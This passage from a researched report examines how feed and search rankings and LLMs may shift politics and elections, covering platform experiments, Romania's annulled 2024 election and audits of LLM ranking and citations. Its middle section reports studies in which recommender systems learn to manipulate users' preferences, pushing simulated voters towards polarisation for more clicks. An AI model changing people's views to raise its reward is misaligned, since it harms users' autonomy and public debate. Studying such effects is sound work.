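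Moving hostile posts changed people's feelings while replacing the whole feed did not, which is harder to explain. Different parts of a feed may have opposing effects that cancel out. Facebook's chronological feed contained less uncivil content, which might have made people more tolerant, but it also contained more politics and more posts from untrustworthy sources. Piccardi and colleagues avoided this problem by moving only the hostile posts. They also measured people's feelings over just ten days, so they may have found an effect that would have faded by the end of a three-month study.

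Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist at Sapienza University of Rome, calls the results from X and Meta complementary in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026). He attributes the shift on X to ranking by engagement, which happened to promote conservative posts in that place and year. If that is right, the same software could move people to the left in a country where left-wing activists attract more reactions.

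The idea that early exposure has lasting effects remains the least tested part of this account. If it were right, recent Facebook users might have reacted more to a change in their feeds than people who had used it for a decade, but Nyhan and colleagues found no such difference. However, they tested demoting like-minded sources, not switching an algorithm on, and many newcomers to Facebook had probably already used other ranked feeds. The evidence for the shift on X also comes from a single experiment, in which only 1,206 people had started without the algorithm. Researchers could test the effect of early exposure by randomly assigning new users to a ranked or chronological feed from their first day, then tracking their opinions and the accounts they choose to follow for a year or more.

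## Could an algorithm shift people's politics without anyone intending it?

A company that wants only clicks could still end up changing its users' politics. The best-known argument for this comes from *Human Compatible* (2019) by Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. Ranking software trained to get clicks can show people what they already like, but Russell argued that it could also get more clicks by changing what they like, so that they become easier to predict. He thinks people with extreme political views are more predictable. If so, the software would get more clicks by making moderates more extreme.

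*The problem of behaviour and preference manipulation in AI systems* (Ashton and Franklin, 2022) quotes Russell's description of an algorithm that learns to modify its environment, "in this case the user's mind", to increase its reward. The software would only need to learn that certain sequences of posts led to more clicks later, and could do so without any concept of politics.

### How a recommender could gain by changing its users

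Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, turned the argument into a formal model. At each step the software has a state (a record of what the user recently clicked), takes an action (recommending an item) and gets a reward (usually a click or a like). The action also affects the next state. The software's goal is to maximise the total:

value = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

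Here r₀ is the reward for the current recommendation, r₁ the reward for the next one, and so on. The discount factor γ (gamma), between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count.

The record of clicks leaves out the user's opinions. Kasirzadeh and Evans give the example of two students, Alice and Bob, who have clicked on the same three articles about student politics. Alice is interested in politics, while Bob clicked because his friends were in the photos, so Alice is more likely to click on the next political article. The model therefore needs a hidden variable for each user's opinions. These opinions affect what the user clicks on, and recommendations can change them. If some opinions lead to more clicks than others, software that maximises total clicks can get more of them by moving users towards those opinions.

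Suppose a user clicks on half of all moderate articles and only 30% of provocative ones, but would click on 70% of partisan articles after reading three provocative ones. Software that predicts only the next click gives no weight to later clicks (a γ of 0), so it cannot gain from changing the user's habits in this way.

| Invented strategy | Chance of a click, first three articles | Chance of a click, later articles | Expected clicks from ten articles |
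|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate articles throughout | 0.5 | 0.5 | 5.0 |
| Three provocative articles, then partisan ones | 0.3 | 0.7 | 5.8 |

A next-click system never shows the provocative articles, because 0.3 is less than 0.5. A system that counts all future clicks equally gets more clicks from the second strategy when it plans for more than six articles.

A next-click system can still change people by accident. It may show partisan posts to a mildly partisan user because the user clicks on them, and the posts may then make the user more partisan. *Ranking for engagement* (Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio, 2026) models a similar loop between users' behaviour and ranking, in which giving more weight to likes and shares increases misinformation and polarisation. Russell's scenario differs because the software gives up clicks now to change the user. A feed full of extreme posts is not evidence of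 this, since extreme posts may also get the most clicks straight away.

X's published formula is close to the next-click kind because it adds up predicted reactions to one post at a time. Other platforms have targeted behaviour beyond the next click. According to *Agentic AI* (2026), YouTube switched its main targets around 2011 and 2012 from the click rate to watch time and session length, which depend partly on what people do after the current video. Researchers at YouTube and Meta have also worked on reinforcement learning, which trains software by trial and error to maximise rewards over many steps. Most recommenders trained this way still use clicks, views or viewing time as the reward, according to *Causally-Informed Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Emotion-Aware Social Media Recommendation* (2025).

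### Incentives that engineers may not notice

Setting γ to 0 may not stop software from changing its users. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) point out in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* that a recommender can become more accurate either by predicting its users better or by ending up with users who are easier to predict. The second can happen if the recommender changes people's interests or drives away users who are hard to predict.

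The researchers tested whether short-sighted software would ignore such an opportunity. In their simplest test, the software repeatedly chose between two moves, one of which lost it half a point immediately but gained it a full point in the next round. Software that maximises only its score in the current round should never choose this move, and with ordinary training it almost never did.

The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many copies of the software side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, the software often learned to make the sacrifice. Each copy was still short-sighted, but selection favoured copies that benefited from their own earlier moves.

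Platforms do something similar when they test several versions of a ranking on different groups of users and keep the best. If a company compares versions by how much people use the app a month later, it could select one that changes its users, even though that version only makes predictions about single posts. Krueger and colleagues did not test this on a real platform, but this seems to me the most realistic way for Russell's scenario to happen.

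The researchers built a simple simulated news site. Showing an article to a simulated user always increased that user's interest in similar articles, and users who liked what they saw came back more often. Population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner, but it also sped up changes in users' interests and in the mix of users. After a few hundred steps, usually only one type of user was left. The researchers stress that they built these shifts into the simulation, so the result shows only that the training method can speed them up. They tried moving each copy of the recommender between separate groups of users so that it could not benefit from its own earlier choices. This worked in the simple tests but not on the news site.

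### Simulated voters who can be polarised

Kasirzadeh and Evans simulated a political news recommender that used reinforcement learning. It offered each simulated user 30 articles, one at a time, from a left-wing, a centrist or a right-wing source. The five users ranged from "strong left" to "strong right". The "strong left" user at first clicked on 40% of left-wing articles and 10% of the others. Whenever simulated users saw an article from the opposing side, they became more likely to click on their own side's articles later, up to a limit of 75%.

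The recommender had no information about this rule, but it learned to exploit it. It spent roughly the first quarter of the session finding out which side a user was on. It then showed left-wing users mostly right-wing articles, which they rarely clicked on, before switching to left-wing ones for the second half. Right-wing users got the reverse. The centrist got recommendations that matched their existing preferences, because the recommender could not polarise them under this rule.

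The assumption about polarisation is doubtful. Kasirzadeh and Evans based it partly on a Twitter experiment by Bail and colleagues, but only Republicans in that experiment clearly reacted against the other side's posts. Levy found no such backlash in a Facebook experiment.

Polarising the users also brought little benefit. A simple rule that recommended the first ten articles at random, then stuck with whichever source had done best, got about as many clicks, so a company could stop polarising users and lose almost none. Yet the software learned to polarise users every time the researchers retrained it, and engineers who looked only at total clicks would have had no reason to notice.

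### Measuring and penalising the shift

Carroll, Dragan, Russell and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, proposed a way to check for such effects before a company launches a new recommender. They trained a model on simulated users' past choices to infer each user's preferences and how they changed, then used it to predict how a different recommender would affect the same users' preferences.

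To judge whether a change was harmful, they measured how well the items a user chose matched the user's initial preferences. They also measured how well the items matched the preferences the user would have developed with random recommendations, a change they call a "natural" shift. The table shows the results for three recommenders. Higher numbers mean a better match.

| Items judged by | Next-click system | Long-run system | Long-run system with penalty |
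|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences at the time of choosing | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Preferences at the start | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Preferences after random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The long-run system got the most engagement, but its users came to choose things they would not have valued at all before. The next-click system pushed users in the same direction, though less strongly. The penalised system was rewarded for all three kinds of fit, and as a result it got about 30% less engagement than the long-run system, which is a large loss for a company that depends on advertising.

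Carroll and colleagues designed the simulation so that manipulating users would benefit the recommender. Users with certain preferences chose less randomly, which made them easier to serve, and all users tended to adopt preferences that the recommender could easily satisfy. The method for predicting shifts ranked the recommenders correctly but overestimated how well the worst one fit users' starting preferences, scoring it at 1.28 instead of −0.08.

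The penalty would also be hard to apply to politics. Someone who changes their mind about a war after reading good reporting has shifted too, and a random feed is not a neutral standard if most available posts come from one side.

### Is it happening on real platforms?

No published study has shown a deployed recommender learning to change its users' politics because doing so made them more profitable or easier to predict. Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2022 that nobody had yet measured how much recommenders manipulate preferences in practice, and most work since has also used models and simulations.

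These results depend heavily on their assumptions. In *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (2025), the opinion of a user who clicks on everything settles at a weighted average:

long-run opinion = η × original opinion + (1 − η) × position of the recommended content

Opinions run from −1 (against) to 1 (in favour). If an opponent of a bill (−1) keeps seeing articles that favour it (1), and their original opinion has a weight η of 0.3, they end up at 0.4, mildly in favour. This formula assumes that articles draw readers towards the views they express. Kasirzadeh and Evans assume instead that articles from the other side push readers further away, so the same articles would make their simulated user a firmer opponent. A follow-up, *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025), examines users who deliberately ignore some recommendations, which can prevent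 the drift but means they read less.

*Polarization Dynamics under Algorithmic Recommendations in LLM-based Online Social Networks* (2026) simulated a social network with LLMs as the users. All four recommendation methods increased polarisation, but they also showed users more posts. The differences in polarisation shrank when the researchers matched the number of posts, so part of the algorithms' apparent effect may come from users seeing more content.

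*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports the closest test on a live platform, a large randomised experiment with a temporary campaign that was meant to promote social good and was not about politics. The campaign changed what users did, the recommender learned from their behaviour, and the platform stayed more engaging after the campaign ended. This is good evidence that a brief change in behaviour can have lasting effects through the recommender, but it does not show a recommender causing the first change in order to benefit from it.

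The experiments on Facebook and X in the previous section cannot settle the question either, because they compared ranked feeds with other feeds. Only a platform could test Russell's argument, by giving some users a ranking trained on next clicks and others a ranking trained on months of use, then tracking whether the second group's political reading drifted further.

### Politicians and publishers learn what travels

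Ranking can also affect politics by changing what people write. David Clementson, a communication researcher at the University of Georgia, argues that ranking by engagement rewards some messages and teaches people which posts spread, which gradually changes what gets posted for everyone to read. Clementson uses this argument in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe* (2026) to explain how the mixed results of the Facebook and X experiments could be compatible with serious harm.

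Experiments on individual users can't detect this effect, because both groups read posts by the same politicians and publishers. Suppose ranking rewards hostile posts, and politicians respond over several years by writing more of them. Hostility among users, on a 100-point scale, rises from 50 to 56 for people with a ranked feed and to 55 for people with a chronological one. An experiment would find a one-point difference and miss the five-point rise that both groups shared.

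The experiments are also too small to change what politicians write. Each of the 2020 Facebook experiments covered only about one in 9,000 of the platform's American users, so a senator would not have noticed if their posts reached slightly fewer of those people.

The political scientist Kevin Munger made a similar objection to the 2020 experiments, arguing that the feedback audiences give to producers is by far the largest effect of social media. Törnberg (2026) goes further in *Do We Need a Distributive Politics of Attention?*, arguing that competition for attention favours the radical right because threats, enemies and broken taboos attract the most attention. Both claims rest on argument rather than measurement, and they need support from evidence about producers, because a null result in a user experiment does not count against them.

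Some of that evidence comes from the US Congress. In *Incivility Is Rising Among American Politicians on Twitter*, Frimer, Aujla and colleagues (2022) scored 1.3 million tweets by members of Congress for the chance that a reader would find them rude. The average rose from 11.8% in 2009 to 14.5% in 2019. Uncivil tweets got more likes and retweets, and politicians whose uncivil tweets got an especially strong response tended to post more of them afterwards. The researchers found no similar rise in House floor speeches, according to the British magazine The Psychologist.

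The study is correlational, and tweets by ordinary Americans also became ruder, although this did not explain the whole rise among politicians. The increase was steepest among liberal Democrats, mostly because of their reactions to Trump. Twitter had no ranked feed until 2016, so for much of the period politicians were learning from likes and retweets. Ranking can strengthen this learning by showing popular posts to more people, but the study did not measure that effect.

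Schöll, Gallego and Le Mens (2024), in *How Politicians Learn from Citizens' Feedback*, studied 1.5 million tweets by members of Spain's national and regional parliaments. Politicians tweeted more about gender issues after their tweets on the subject got more retweets or likes. Women got a larger boost in retweets and likes than men for these tweets, which contributed to their specialising in the subject.

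American candidates did not behave this way. Ramaswamy and Bailey (2026) analysed over 3.4 million tweets from the 2020 and 2022 campaigns in *Does User Engagement Shape Congressional Candidates' Issue Agendas on Twitter?* Tweets about divisive subjects such as guns, abortion and Trump's impeachment got much more engagement than those about the economy or health care. Yet candidates mostly tweeted about the issues voters said they cared about, and those who gained the most engagement from divisive subjects were no more likely to raise them. One reason may be that the extra engagement shrinks as a candidate posts more on a divisive subject.

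This study is the best evidence against the idea that politicians write whatever gets clicks. However, it covers the subjects politicians write about, while Frimer and colleagues measured tone, and a candidate can stick to health care while becoming much ruder about it. The study also provides little evidence about commercial publishers and full-time activists, who don't answer to voters and may depend more on reach for their income.

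## Could a platform swing an election?

A platform could affect an election by changing who votes or whom they vote for. The evidence suggests either could decide a very close race, but nobody has shown that a platform's operator has done this. An extra voter moves the margin by one vote, while a voter who switches sides moves it by two, because one candidate loses a vote and the other gains it.

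### Getting one side's supporters to vote

The best-known experiment on turnout ran on Facebook on 2 November 2010, the day of the US congressional elections. *A 61-Million-Person Experiment in Social Influence and Political Mobilization* (Bond, Fariss and colleagues, 2012) reports that about 60 million adult users saw a message at the top of their feeds encouraging them to vote. The message included a link to polling places, an "I Voted" button and pictures of up to six friends who had already clicked the button. About 611,000 randomly chosen users saw the message without the pictures, and about 613,000 saw no message.

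People who saw their friends' faces were 2.08 percentage points more likely to click "I Voted" than those who saw the plain message. But *Social networks and voter turnout* reports a gap of only 0.39 points in actual voting, based on public voting records for a smaller sample. Some people had evidently clicked without voting. The plain message had no measurable effect on turnout.

Close friends of people who saw the faces also became slightly more likely to vote. Bond and colleagues estimated that the message produced about 60,000 votes directly and another 280,000 through friends, together equal to 0.14% of the voting-age population. They counted only users they could have matched to voting records, so the true number may be higher. The indirect figure is less certain than the direct one because it multiplies a very small effect by a very large number of friendships.

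In *Social influence and political mobilization* (2017), Jones, Bond and colleagues reported repeating the experiment at the 2012 presidential election. Turnout rose again, even though reminders usually have less effect when campaigns are already urging everyone to vote.

Facebook showed these messages to users regardless of party. In The New Republic's *Facebook Could Decide an Election Without Anyone Ever Finding Out* (2014), Harvard law professor Jonathan Zittrain asked what would happen if Facebook instead reminded only one side's supporters to vote, which it could do by working out which candidate each user preferred. He called this "digital gerrymandering", after the practice of drawing electoral districts to help one party. WBUR (2014) quotes the definition as a site distributing information "in a manner that serves its own ideological agenda".

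The 2010 results give a rough idea of the effect. Suppose 5 million people vote in an election, 1 million of them use the platform, and half of those users support candidate A. If the platform reminds only these 500,000 people to vote, a 0.39-point increase in turnout brings A about 1,950 extra votes. If the indirect effect is also as large as Bond and colleagues estimated, their friends cast another 9,100. If 80% of these friends vote for A and the rest for the other candidate, they add about 5,500 votes to A's margin. The total gain in A's margin is then about 7,400 votes, or 0.15% of all votes.

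No evidence has emerged that Facebook or any other platform showed voting reminders selectively to help one party. A person who gets no reminder has little reason to suspect that others did. But a reminder looks the same to everyone who receives it, so volunteers who compared their feeds on election day could detect a partisan pattern far more easily than they could detect a small change to ranking.

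### Search results that favour one candidate

Robert Epstein, an American psychologist (not the Epstein who led the study of values on X), and Ronald Robertson published the best-known experiments on persuasion in 2015, in *The search engine manipulation effect (SEME)*. In the American experiments, participants read short descriptions of two candidates for prime minister of Australia, Julia Gillard and Tony Abbott, and said whom they would vote for. They then spent up to 15 minutes on a mock search engine with 30 results, which linked to real web pages. One group saw pages favouring Gillard first, another saw pages favouring Abbott first, and a third saw a mixture. Afterwards, all the participants said again whom they would vote for.

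Epstein and Robertson ran five experiments with 4,556 people in total. The last took place in India during the 2014 parliamentary election, with undecided voters and the real candidates.

| Participants | Rise in support for the favoured candidate | Approximate net switchers per 100 people |
|---|---|---|
| 306 people in San Diego, three experiments | 37% to 63% | 18 to 32 |
| 2,100 Americans online | 37.1% | 19 |
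| 2,150 undecided voters in India | 10.6% | 3 to 4 |

The middle column shows the researchers' own measure, the percentage increase in the number of people who would vote for the favoured candidate. This is easy to misread. If 50 out of 100 people initially prefer that candidate, a rise of 37.1% brings the number to about 69, so about 19 people have switched. The last column shows the results of this conversion, using a starting share of one third for India, where there were three candidates. *The Multiple Platforms Effect (MPE)*, a later paper in the same series, describes the 2015 result as a shift in the preferences of "between 20% and 80% of undecided voters", which makes it sound much larger.

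Few participants noticed the bias. In the online American experiment 8.6% did, and *Can biased search results change people’s opinions about anything at all?* (2024) notes that they moved even further towards the favoured candidate than those who didn't. The researchers could hide the bias from everyone by placing one result for the other candidate near the top of the page.

Warnings may still help, since the people who noticed may have read the results more closely. In a 2017 follow-up, *Suppressing the Search Engine Manipulation Effect*, Epstein, Robertson and two colleagues assigned warnings at random. Support for the favoured candidate rose by 39.0% without a warning, 22.1% with a short one and 13.8% with a detailed one. Alternating the results between the candidates removed the effect.

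Later experiments have repeated the main finding many times. In one, reported in *The Answer Bot Effect (ABE)* (2022), 208 people used biased search results, and support for the favoured candidate rose by 44.1%. Participants' impression of that candidate barely changed, from 7.10 to 6.90, but their impression of the opponent fell from 7.07 to 4.42, so the bias worked by damaging the opponent.

Many of these replications come from Epstein's own research programme and use the same kind of mock search engine. Draws and colleagues (2021) got a different result in *This Is Not What We Ordered*. They gave people equal numbers of search results for and against a position on a debated topic and changed only the ranking. People's attitudes shifted by about the same amount whichever side came first. Further analysis suggested that people tend to adopt the majority view among the pages they open. If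 so, ranking affects opinions mainly when it keeps people from reading one side at all, which a long list of real search results could easily do.

### From the laboratory to millions of votes

In July 2019 Epstein told a US Senate committee that bias in Google's results had probably given Hillary Clinton at least 2.6 million votes in 2016. He had based this estimate on the size of the laboratory effect and 13,207 election-related searches saved from the computers of 95 people. Donald Trump repeated the claim on Twitter a month later and put the number as high as 16 million. Google rejected the claim.

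The searches are weak evidence for the claim. They can show that results leaned towards Clinton by some measure, but not that Google ranked them to help her or that they changed anyone's vote. Two audits described earlier, one by *The Economist* and one led by Epstein's co-author Robertson, found no sign that Google's ranking favoured the left.

The effect is also unlikely to be as large in a presidential election as it was in the laboratory. Most Americans know nothing about Australian politicians, so the participants learned nearly everything they knew about them from 15 minutes of reading. In India, where people knew the candidates, the effect was less than a third as large. By November 2016, American voters had been hearing about Clinton and Trump for decades.

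Participants also gave their second answer minutes after reading the results, while real voters may have days or weeks to forget what they read. Epstein's group has replied that real voters are exposed to bias many times. *The "multiple exposure effect" (MEE)* (2025) reports that support for the favoured candidate rose by 14.3% after one biased search, 20.2% after two and 22.6% after three, with each further search adding less. But these searches were all biased in the same direction, and participants heard nothing from the other side in between.

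Real voters also hear from television, friends and the campaigns themselves. In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2018), Kalla and Broockman combined 49 field experiments on methods such as canvassing, phone calls and mail. Their best estimate of the average effect on whom Americans voted for in general elections was zero. This makes a shift of 19 voters in 100 hard to believe, but it doesn't rule out some effect from hidden bias, because people may discount an open appeal from a campaign more than a search result they take to be neutral.

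However, years of slanted content have changed how people vote. *The Fox News Effect* (DellaVigna and Kaplan, 2007) compared American towns whose cable companies had added Fox News by 2000 with similar towns without it. The channel raised the Republican share of the presidential vote by 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points. *The Effect of Social Media on Elections*, by Fujiwara, Müller and Schwarz, estimated Twitter's effect using its early spread in the home counties of people who attended a 2007 festival in Texas. It found that Twitter lowered the Republican share of the vote in 2016 and 2020, perhaps because its relatively liberal content at the time put moderates off Trump. Neither study isolates the effect of ranking, but both suggest that a medium can move a national vote by a fraction of a percentage point or somewhat more without anyone proving it at the time.

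### How many votes could a tilt move?

An invented calculation shows what a claim about persuasion depends on. Take 5 million voters again. Suppose 20% use the platform, 10% of those users are persuadable, and a tilt gets 5% of the persuadable users to switch sides:

5,000,000 × 0.20 × 0.10 × 0.05 = 5,000 voters

Each switch takes a vote from one candidate and gives it to the other, so the margin moves by 10,000 votes, or 0.2 percentage points. A candidate who would have lost 50.05% to 49.95% would win. The next table shows the effect of changing one input at a time, and then all three.

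| Change to the assumptions | Voters who switch | Change in margin (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5,000 | 0.2 |
| 60% use the platform | 15,000 | 0.6 |
| 3% of users are persuadable | 1,500 | 0.06 |
| 20% of users are persuadable | 10,000 | 0.4 |
| 1% of persuadable users switch | 1,000 | 0.04 |
| 19% of persuadable users switch | 19,000 | 0.76 |
| 60% use it, 20% are persuadable, 19% switch | 114,000 | 4.56 |

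Surveys measure the first input well, since pollsters regularly ask people which platforms they use and whether they vote. The second is harder to measure. Polls count voters who say they are undecided, but some of them have a preference they won't admit, and some who sound certain change their minds. The search experiments can't help, because they were designed to study undecided people.

The switching rate is the least certain of the three. The 19% comes from Americans judging Australian politicians, while the Indian experiment suggests 3% or 4% and the campaign experiments suggest a figure near zero. Feed experiments have mostly measured opinions instead of votes, and the X experiment that changed opinions on current issues did not change party identification.

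The 2020 study that paid people to leave Facebook did include questions about votes. The estimated effect was a drop of 0.026 in net votes for Trump, though this result was inconclusive. If the figure means Trump votes minus Biden votes per person, the same effect on 1 million users would move the margin by 26,000 votes, or about 0.5 points. This would be the effect of Facebook as a whole, so a modest change to its ranking would probably do less.

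A tilt of 0.2 points would leave most national elections unchanged. But George W. Bush won Florida in 2000, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes. A platform that could identify persuadable users in the closest districts would need to switch far fewer votes than a national calculation suggests.

### Romania's annulled election

On 24 November 2024 Călin Georgescu, a little-known far-right independent, won the first round of Romania's presidential election with nearly 23% of the vote. Four weeks earlier, polls had put him below 1%. The intelligence services alleged that a coordinated campaign on TikTok had promoted him, and they hinted that a foreign state was behind it. The Constitutional Court then annulled the election on 6 December.

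The alleged campaign came from outside TikTok. *Manipularea algoritmilor și instrumentalizarea influencerilor* (2025), a report by VIGINUM, the French agency that tracks foreign interference online, describes how it worked, drawing mostly on Romanian documents and press investigations. Organisers on Telegram and Discord handed out ready-made videos and told people to edit them so that TikTok would treat them as original. They also told people to post comments praising Georgescu under popular videos, including those of rival candidates. TikTok's recommender system treated this activity as a growing trend and showed more of Georgescu to people who had been watching something else.

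More than a hundred influencers also took part, apparently without understanding the plan. They were paid about €78 per 20,000 followers to describe an ideal president without naming anyone. Coordinated accounts then filled the comments with Georgescu's name. A separate donor gave at least $381,000 through TikTok's gift system to influencers who openly supported Georgescu.

Who was behind this and how large it was are still disputed. The intelligence services reported about 25,000 accounts. *The Foreign Censorship Threat Part II* (2026), a report by Republican staff of the House Judiciary Committee who regard the EU's rules as censorship, quotes TikTok telling the European Commission in December 2024 that it had found no evidence of such a network linked to Georgescu's campaign. The report also cites press articles saying that another Romanian party had paid for the campaign. But TikTok later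 reported removing a network of about 27,000 fake accounts. According to VIGINUM, these mainly promoted a different party, the nationalist AUR, and Georgescu to a lesser extent.

TikTok itself could have tilted its feed by changing the ranking rules, without using fake accounts. The outsiders in Romania could not change those rules, so they fed false signals into the ranking system. Users might see the same extra videos in either case, but an outside campaign leaves accounts, payments and chat messages that police and journalists can find. Evidence of a change by the operator would be in the company's code, settings and internal messages.

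Romanian officials made both accusations. According to ANSA (2024), they said that TikTok's algorithms had amplified Georgescu's content at other candidates' expense. TikTok denied any preferential treatment, as Morucci (2024) reported in *Romania’s elections “TikTokgate” continues*. Before the repeat election in May 2025, tests by the campaign group Global Witness found that TikTok showed mostly far-right content to accounts with balanced interests, according to a parliamentary question by Barna and Vasile-Voiculescu (2025), *Inquiry on DSA enforcement*. This could result from popular far-right videos, more fake engagement or a deliberate tilt, and the tests could not distinguish between these causes.

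No one has shown how many votes the campaign produced, either. According to VSquare, a network of investigative journalists, the court did not address this because it considered unequal conditions between the candidates reason enough to annul the result. VIGINUM cautions that a candidate's heavy presence online cannot by itself explain people's votes. The invented calculation supports this. About 9.2 million Romanians voted. If half of them used TikTok, even the high assumptions that 20% of those users were persuadable and 19% of the persuadable switched give about 175,000 votes, while Georgescu got more than 2 million.

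A first round with many candidates is easier to move than a contest between two familiar ones, so those assumptions may be too low. But much of Georgescu's support was probably real. In the repeat election, from which he was barred, the nationalist George Simion won 41% in the first round before losing the run-off. In 2024, however, Elena Lasconi finished second and reached the run-off by only about 2,700 votes over the prime minister, Marcel Ciolacu, so a small effect on either candidate's supporters could have changed the order.

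The European Commission opened an inquiry into TikTok on 17 December 2024 under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. *Commission opens formal proceedings against TikTok on election risks* (2024) limits the inquiry to how TikTok handled the risk of others manipulating its recommender system and to its policies on political advertising. In opening the inquiry, the Commission did not accuse TikTok of tilting its own feed.

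Nearly two years later, the Commission has published no finding on the election. In January 2026 it was still collecting facts and data, according to Romania Insider's *European Commission still investigating TikTok’s interference in Romania’s cancelled 2024 elections* (2026). In September Nathalie Loiseau, who chairs the European Parliament's special committee on protecting democracy, urged the Commission to publish its results (Digi24's *Bruxelles-ul, îndemnat să publice ancheta privind anularea alegerilor*, 2026). On 8 October a Commission spokesman said TikTok could be fined up to 6% of its worldwide turnover, but the Commission had not found the company guilty of anything, according to Hodea's *TikTok riscă o amendă de până la 6% din cifra de afaceri* (2026).

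The European Commission reached a preliminary finding against TikTok's recommender system on 6 November 2026, but *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* concerns repeated videos about subjects such as sadness and body image, and their effect on users' mental health. It does not mention Romania or elections.

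## What changes when AI models choose or write the news?

Feeds and search engines mostly choose among articles and posts that people wrote. An LLM can read the text itself and write new text. This gives its operator control at three more points: when the LLM ranks posts by their content, picks the sources for an answer, and rewrites or summarises an article.

Software can rank posts with an LLM by putting the text of perhaps a hundred of them into a prompt, along with an instruction such as "choose the ten most informative". The LLM replies with the numbers of the ten posts it chose. X's ranking model has a design based on a language model, but it ranks posts by predicted reactions. An LLM that ranks by content can favour a viewpoint in a post that nobody has reacted to yet.

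An assistant with web access answers a question about the news by turning it into search queries, opening some of the results and writing an answer from them, usually with links. The operator can affect each step, for example by choosing the search engine, paying certain publishers for their articles, or instructing the model to distrust others. Readers could open the links and judge for themselves, but most don't. In a British survey covered by Reeves (2026) in *Unreliable AI answers are ‘good enough’ for most users of platforms*, about a quarter of ChatGPT users said they followed its links.

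A summary gives the operator control over the wording, even when readers have chosen the story themselves. It can also present a joke as news. X has a tab where Grok, the chatbot made by Musk's company xAI, summarises trending stories from popular posts. The Columbia Journalism Review reported that one summary described the basketball player Klay Thompson as accused of vandalising houses with bricks, which is basketball slang for badly missed shots.

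### How two accurate summaries can differ in slant

Suppose a city council votes 8 to 7 to open a shelter for 200 asylum seekers. It will cost €4 million, of which the state pays €3 million. Police have found no rise in crime near the city's existing shelter, and 600 residents have signed a petition against the new one. An LLM could write either of these summaries:

- The council approved a shelter for 200 asylum seekers on Tuesday. The state will pay €3 million of the €4 million cost, and police have found no rise in crime near the existing shelter. A petition against the plan drew 600 signatures.
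- Six hundred residents signed a petition against it, but the council pushed through a €4 million shelter for 200 migrants on Tuesday, by a single vote.

Both versions would pass a fact-check. The first puts the petition last and leaves out the narrow vote. The second opens with the petition and leaves out the state's money and the police finding. It also says "pushed through" instead of "approved" and "migrants" instead of "asylum seekers". An operator could get either version with a short instruction about what to emphasise, and could give different versions to different readers.

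A few added words can make a factual sentence appear partisan. *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (Koch and Posztos, 2026) compares Wikipedia with Grokipedia, an encyclopedia that xAI's model writes. Both say that Mike DeWine, the Republican governor of Ohio, signed a law against most abortions in April 2019, but only Grokipedia's sentence begins "A longstanding pro-life advocate". A classifier put the probability that the author supports conservatives near zero for Wikipedia's sentence and near one for Grokipedia's.

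### What LLMs pick when they rank posts

*Polarization by Default* (Pagan, Barrie and colleagues, April 2026) is the broadest test of LLM ranking so far. The audit used 5,000 posts each from X, Bluesky and Reddit. In each trial, a model was given 100 random posts from one platform and asked for the top ten. The audit ran 100 trials for every combination of platform, model and instruction, so the models made 54,000 picks from 540,000 posts, counting repeats. The models were OpenAI's GPT-4o Mini, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. One of the six instructions was just "Rank these posts", and the others asked for posts that were interesting, popular, engaging, informative or likely to provoke debate.

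All three models favoured polarised posts. On a polarisation scale from 0 to 1, the posts they chose from X scored about 0.20 higher than the average available post. The increase was about 0.10 on Reddit and Bluesky, where posts already averaged about 0.8 and had less room to rise. The models favoured polarised posts even when given no editorial aim, and polarisation rose more when they were told only to rank the posts (0.21) than when they were asked for engagement (0.16).

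The researchers could estimate authors' politics only on X, where profiles include a short biography. The last column is each group's starting share plus the average change.

| Author's leaning | Share of available posts | Share of chosen posts |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 17.9% | about 27% |
| Right | 43.4% | about 39% |
| Unknown | 36.6% | about 32% |

Left-leaning authors got about 50% more space. Right-leaning authors still wrote more of the chosen posts than they did on these averages, although Pagan and colleagues write that the models "invert" the platform's political composition.

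The tilt appeared with all three models and largely persisted across instructions. Asking for debate gave left-leaning authors a gain of almost 17 percentage points, and asking only for a ranking gave them 14 points. But asking for popular posts almost removed their gain, and asking for engagement gave right-leaning authors a gain of 3.6 points. Changing one phrase in a prompt can therefore considerably change the political balance of a feed.

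The models saw only the text of each post, without the author's name or the number of likes, so they must have preferred something that was more common in left-leaning authors' posts. That may partly be subject matter, since the models favoured news and social issues over daily life. The result is less secure than would be expected from the number of trials, because all the X posts came from 279 accounts and a few prolific authors could have produced much of the tilt. The study also relied on two other LLMs to guess the authors' politics, and it showed the ranking models at most the first 200 characters of each post.

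Bluesky already offers such a product, an assistant called Attie. According to Engadget's *Bluesky's next product is an AI assistant*, Attie builds a feed from a description in ordinary language, such as a request for electronic music from people in the user's network. Attie runs on Claude, but the audit does not show that Attie's feeds lean left. Attie builds each feed from the user's own instructions instead of picking ten posts out of a hundred.

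### Which outlets AI assistants cite

In January 2026 the Institute for Public Policy Research, a left-leaning British think tank, put 100 news questions to four AI tools with personalisation switched off. Its report, *Revealed* (2026), found that ChatGPT cited the *Guardian* in 58% of its answers, the *Telegraph* in 4% and the *Daily Mail* in none. ChatGPT and Google's Gemini never cited the BBC, the country's most widely used news source. Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, cited the BBC in 52.5% of cases, and Perplexity did so in 36%.

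The *Guardian* leans left and the *Telegraph* and *Mail* lean right, so a British reader could easily see a political tilt. Commercial arrangements may explain much of it. The *Guardian* has a licensing deal with OpenAI, and the BBC has tried to stop AI companies from using its articles. A contract can tilt the sources just as a list of approved outlets can, without anyone considering politics. The test was small, and only 61 of the 100 questions produced an AI Overview, but the difference between 58% and 4% is far too large to be chance.

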